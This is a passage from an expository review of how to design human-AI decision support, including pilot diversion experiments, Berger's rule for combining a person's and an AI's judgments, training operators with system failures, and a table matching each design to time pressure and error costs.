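| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
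|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the increase with recommendations alone was statistically significant. With eight pilots in each group, the differences between the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. The pilots did best on this measure without AI.

Highlights can influence people's choices even without a recommendation. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including those in Berlin, which was a better choice than Hanover. Pilots knew that a slightly wet runway wasn't a serious problem, but many found the red hard to ignore.

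Continuous support had clearer advantages for speed. After an engine failure, pilots with continuous support decided 99 seconds faster than those with facts only, and pilots with the combined version decided 119 seconds faster. When a passenger had a heart attack, the combined version was 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073). Many of these pilots had already picked an airport for an urgent emergency, so the recommendation only had to confirm their plan. Pilots gained no such speed when Hamburg closed, because they had prepared for a different kind of problem.

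In the two scenarios where the recommended airport was a good option, nearly all the pilots chose it, including those who saw no recommendation, so the study can't show whether continuous support increases under-reliance. But it does suggest that moving some of the thinking to before the emergency could reduce the conflict between checking and acting quickly. This seems to suit pilots. In an earlier study, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, they refused to work out how far to trust a system during an emergency, and seemed to prefer unobtrusive hints to a ranked list of airports.

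An experiment on icing also favours displays that report a problem over those that command a response. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with one type of display, the other, or neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display, particularly if the display gave commands.

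Zhang and colleagues describe a similar design in medicine, a system built by Lindvall and colleagues that directs pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumour, without showing its own conclusion. The system has a low threshold for marking an area, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in the marked areas can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. This works because an expert can quickly dismiss a false lead but can't easily search the whole image.

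### Combining independent judgments

If an organisation combines operators' judgments with the system's by a fixed rule, operators don't have to judge the system's output. Berger and colleagues propose a rule in which a person and an AI system assess each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. Neither person sees the AI's answer before giving their own.

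This amounts to a majority vote among two people and a machine. If each person is right with probability *q*, the AI is right with probability *m* and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

qm + q²(1 − m) + (1 − q)mq.

When all three are right 80% of the time, the rule is right 89.6% of the time. If the people are right only 60% of the time and the AI 90%, the rule is right 79% of the time, so the AI would do better alone.

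Berger and colleagues applied the rule to their ten datasets and compared it with giving people the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. It also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where the second person's decision was little better than chance.

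The gain came mostly from a change of bias, as the rule gave the AI's answer more weight. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, hardly better than the 0.4 of people who received advice, but c moves from 0.6 to −0.3. On these averages, always taking the AI's answer would have settled the disagreements about equally well, although the rule has the advantage that a person supports every decision.

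The rule can therefore be the wrong choice when accepting an incorrect output is very costly. Compared with advice, it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so in every 100 decisions the rule led to

0.77 × 10.4 ≈ 8.0 fewer correct outputs rejected, and

0.23 × 11.9 ≈ 2.7 more incorrect outputs accepted.

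It does more harm than good if accepting an incorrect output is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

The rule also needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases. Their results come from combining judgments that people had already made, so nobody knew they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor who knows a colleague and an AI system disagree may think harder or guess which answer came from the colleague.

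The right rule for combining a person's reports with a system's can depend on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. Suppose a person and a system each detect 90% of events and give a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, with independent errors. If the organisation acts only when both report an event, it catches 81% of events and responds to 1% of harmless cases. If it acts when either reports one, it catches 99% and responds to 19%. Both rules raise d′ for detecting events from about 2.6 to 3.2, but they shift the bias in opposite directions. Requiring both reports makes sense before an irreversible action such as a military strike, while acting on either makes sense when a missed event could kill someone. The improvement would be smaller if the person and the system tended to make the same mistakes.

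### Training with the system's failures

An operator who has never seen a system fail may not know what to look for. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience rare failures of a decision aid while learning to use it in a simulated process control task. These participants later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. The training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it, and the experiment had only 24 participants.

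Schuler describes a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which an automation error changed people's behaviour more than experience of the aid working well did. Failures are therefore a powerful way to teach people, but a few of them can make people too sceptical.

*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) describes an exercise meant to teach people when to rely on an AI system that detected fake reviews. The participants looked for faults in the system. Afterwards, they relied on it less but were no better at choosing when to rely on it.

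Training is more likely to help operators tell correct outputs from incorrect ones if it teaches them to recognise the situations in which the system fails, as photographers learn that automatic exposure can fail in snow. It should also include correct outputs that look wrong, or operators may learn to reject anything unusual. Training takes staff away from their work, but it adds no delay when an alert sounds, so it is one of the few designs that can help an operator who has only seconds to respond.

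### Matching the design to the work

None of these experiments compared all the designs on one task, so the matches in the table are partly inferred from how each design works. Explanations belong in the table only where they make an output quicker to check, as the drawn routes did in the maze experiments.

| Design | Time to decide | Costs that suit it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule to follow the output | Seconds | Rejection is worse | None at the time, so it suits outputs that operators can't check |
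| Graded alarm | Seconds or minutes | Either, if the grades match the costs | None, but a quick check helps with uncertain alerts |
| Confidence display | Seconds or minutes | Acceptance is worse, if operators reject all low-confidence outputs | None, but the confidence must be accurate |
| Training with failures | Seconds or longer | Either, if it teaches when the system fails | Visible signs of a likely failure |
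| Continuous support | Little time in the emergency, but plenty before it | Acceptance is worse | Facts that operators can check in advance |
| Explanation that is easy to check | Minutes or longer | Either | Evidence that shows whether the output is right |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Minutes or hours | Acceptance is worse | Enough for operators to judge the case alone |
| Withholding unsure advice | Minutes or hours | Acceptance is worse | Enough for operators to beat the system on the cases it leaves them |
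| Second person breaks ties | Hours | Rejection is worse, or the costs are similar | Enough for each person to judge the case, but no need to check the system's reasons |
| Person and system must both agree to act | Minutes or hours | A needless action is worse than a missed event | Enough for a separate human judgment |
| Either person or system can trigger action | Seconds or longer | A missed event is worse than a needless action | Enough for a separate human judgment |
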